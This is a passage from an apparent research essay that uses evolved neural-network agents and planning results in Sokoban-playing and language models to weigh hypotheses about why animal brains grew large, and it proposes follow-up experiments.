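Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, used this method to test the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved because they help animals cope with change. Their agents searched a grid for food, gaining a point for each edible item and losing one for each poisonous item. Colour showed which items were edible, and the colours changed with the season. Each population evolved for 400 generations in an environment with one to four seasons. Agents learned during their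 lives, but their offspring inherited only the weights their parents started with.

In half of the experiments, an agent paid for its size at every step:

energy used = 0.01 × current size / starting size.

The starting size was 254 connections and nodes. An agent twice that size used two points over a 100-step episode instead of one, so it had to find one more edible item to break even.

When larger networks needed no extra energy, the number of seasons made no significant difference to network size. When they did need extra energy, more seasons led to smaller networks (correlation −0.43), the opposite of what the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. Agents with four seasons gained about 3.6 fewer points of food per episode than those with one, so they had less energy to support a large network. This agrees with the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that brains can grow only if an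 animal obtains more energy or saves it elsewhere.

However, the task may not have needed much flexibility. Within a run, each colour was always edible or always poisonous, so an agent could memorise up to eight colours and ignore the seasons. Networks penalised for their size did about as well as larger ones that weren't, which suggests that extra size had little use. Growth in the runs without this penalty isn't good evidence of selection for size, because mutations often added nodes but never deleted them directly.

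In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) made some of the changes unpredictable by choosing new colours whenever the season changed. They also compared populations that had always lived with four seasons to populations that had started with one. The idea for this comparison came from birds, which usually seem to have evolved larger brains before they moved into variable habitats.

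Populations that began in the stable world shrank after the seasons started to change, but most still ended up with larger networks than populations that had always lived with change. When the changes were unpredictable, they also found more food than the populations that had always lived with change. Their networks were larger because of their earlier history, but someone who saw only the final populations might have concluded that unpredictable seasons favour large networks.

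This is a useful warning about the animal correlations, but it doesn't show that size caused the better performance. A simple world may have let the agents evolve a good way of learning before they needed it, much as easy levels help a Sokoban agent start to improve. To separate this effect from that of size, the researchers would have to compare populations with each history using networks of the same size. The growth in the stable world was also very slight, with a correlation of 0.037 between generation and size.

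Harder tasks can sometimes produce larger networks. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (2015), agents evolved to make decisions about stimuli of varying difficulty. Agents given the easiest stimuli ended with about 15 to 20 connections. Those given the hardest had nearly 35, and the number still seemed to be rising. A demand can evidently increase or decrease network size, because it can make a larger network more useful while leaving less energy to run it.

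Evolved networks could separate the effect of food being hard to find from the effect of its energy content. These are difficult to separate in primates because fruit is both hard to find and rich in energy. Researchers could double the energy in each item without making it harder to find, or make it harder to find and raise its energy to compensate. If making food harder to find enlarges networks only when energy is plentiful, both versions of the ecological hypothesis would be partly right.

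None of these experiments measured planning. To connect them with the Sokoban results, researchers would let the number of channels evolve, penalize agents for having more of them, and test the final networks with edits. They would also need populations in which agents survived at random, to measure how much mutation alone changes network size. The main difficulty is the amount of training. A population of 150 networks over 400 generations contains 60,000 lifetimes, a thousand times as many as the 60-agent experiment, so the agents would need a game they could learn much faster than Sokoban.

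### Which animal claims the network results reach

Existing network results are most relevant to the claim that a larger brain makes behaviour more flexible. They support a modest version of this claim, since the planned noun controls the choice of article more reliably in larger Qwen-3 models. But they weaken the claim that size alone is decisive, because DRC(3,3) seems to plan much further ahead than far larger language models. Crows also count against that claim, since they match apes on the cylinder task despite their smaller brains. MacLean and colleagues' correlation concerns inhibition, which none of the planning studies tested, so the network results are not evidence for or against it.

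Network results also suggest that a demand could improve planning without enlarging the brain. DRC(3,3) solved more medium levels after training on them, with no change in size, although nobody has tested whether its plans got longer. If animals respond similarly, comparisons of brain size wouldn't show the effect. Group life could then still improve planning, even though DeCasien and colleagues found that group size doesn't predict brain size.

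Ordinary training runs provide no evidence on whether foraging demands enlarged primate brains. The evolved networks and the brain-growth model are relevant to this question, and they make it harder to infer a cause from a correlation, but they can't identify the cause in any real lineage. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that even experiments on living animals might not settle the question for humans, because the causes may have differed between lineages.

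The social hypothesis has barely been tested in trained networks. Putting several agents on one Sokoban board would add an ecological demand as much as a social one, because the agents would get in each other's way and make the puzzle harder. A better test would keep the levels and the number of agents the same, and compare agents whose partners follow a fixed routine with agents whose partners respond to what they do.
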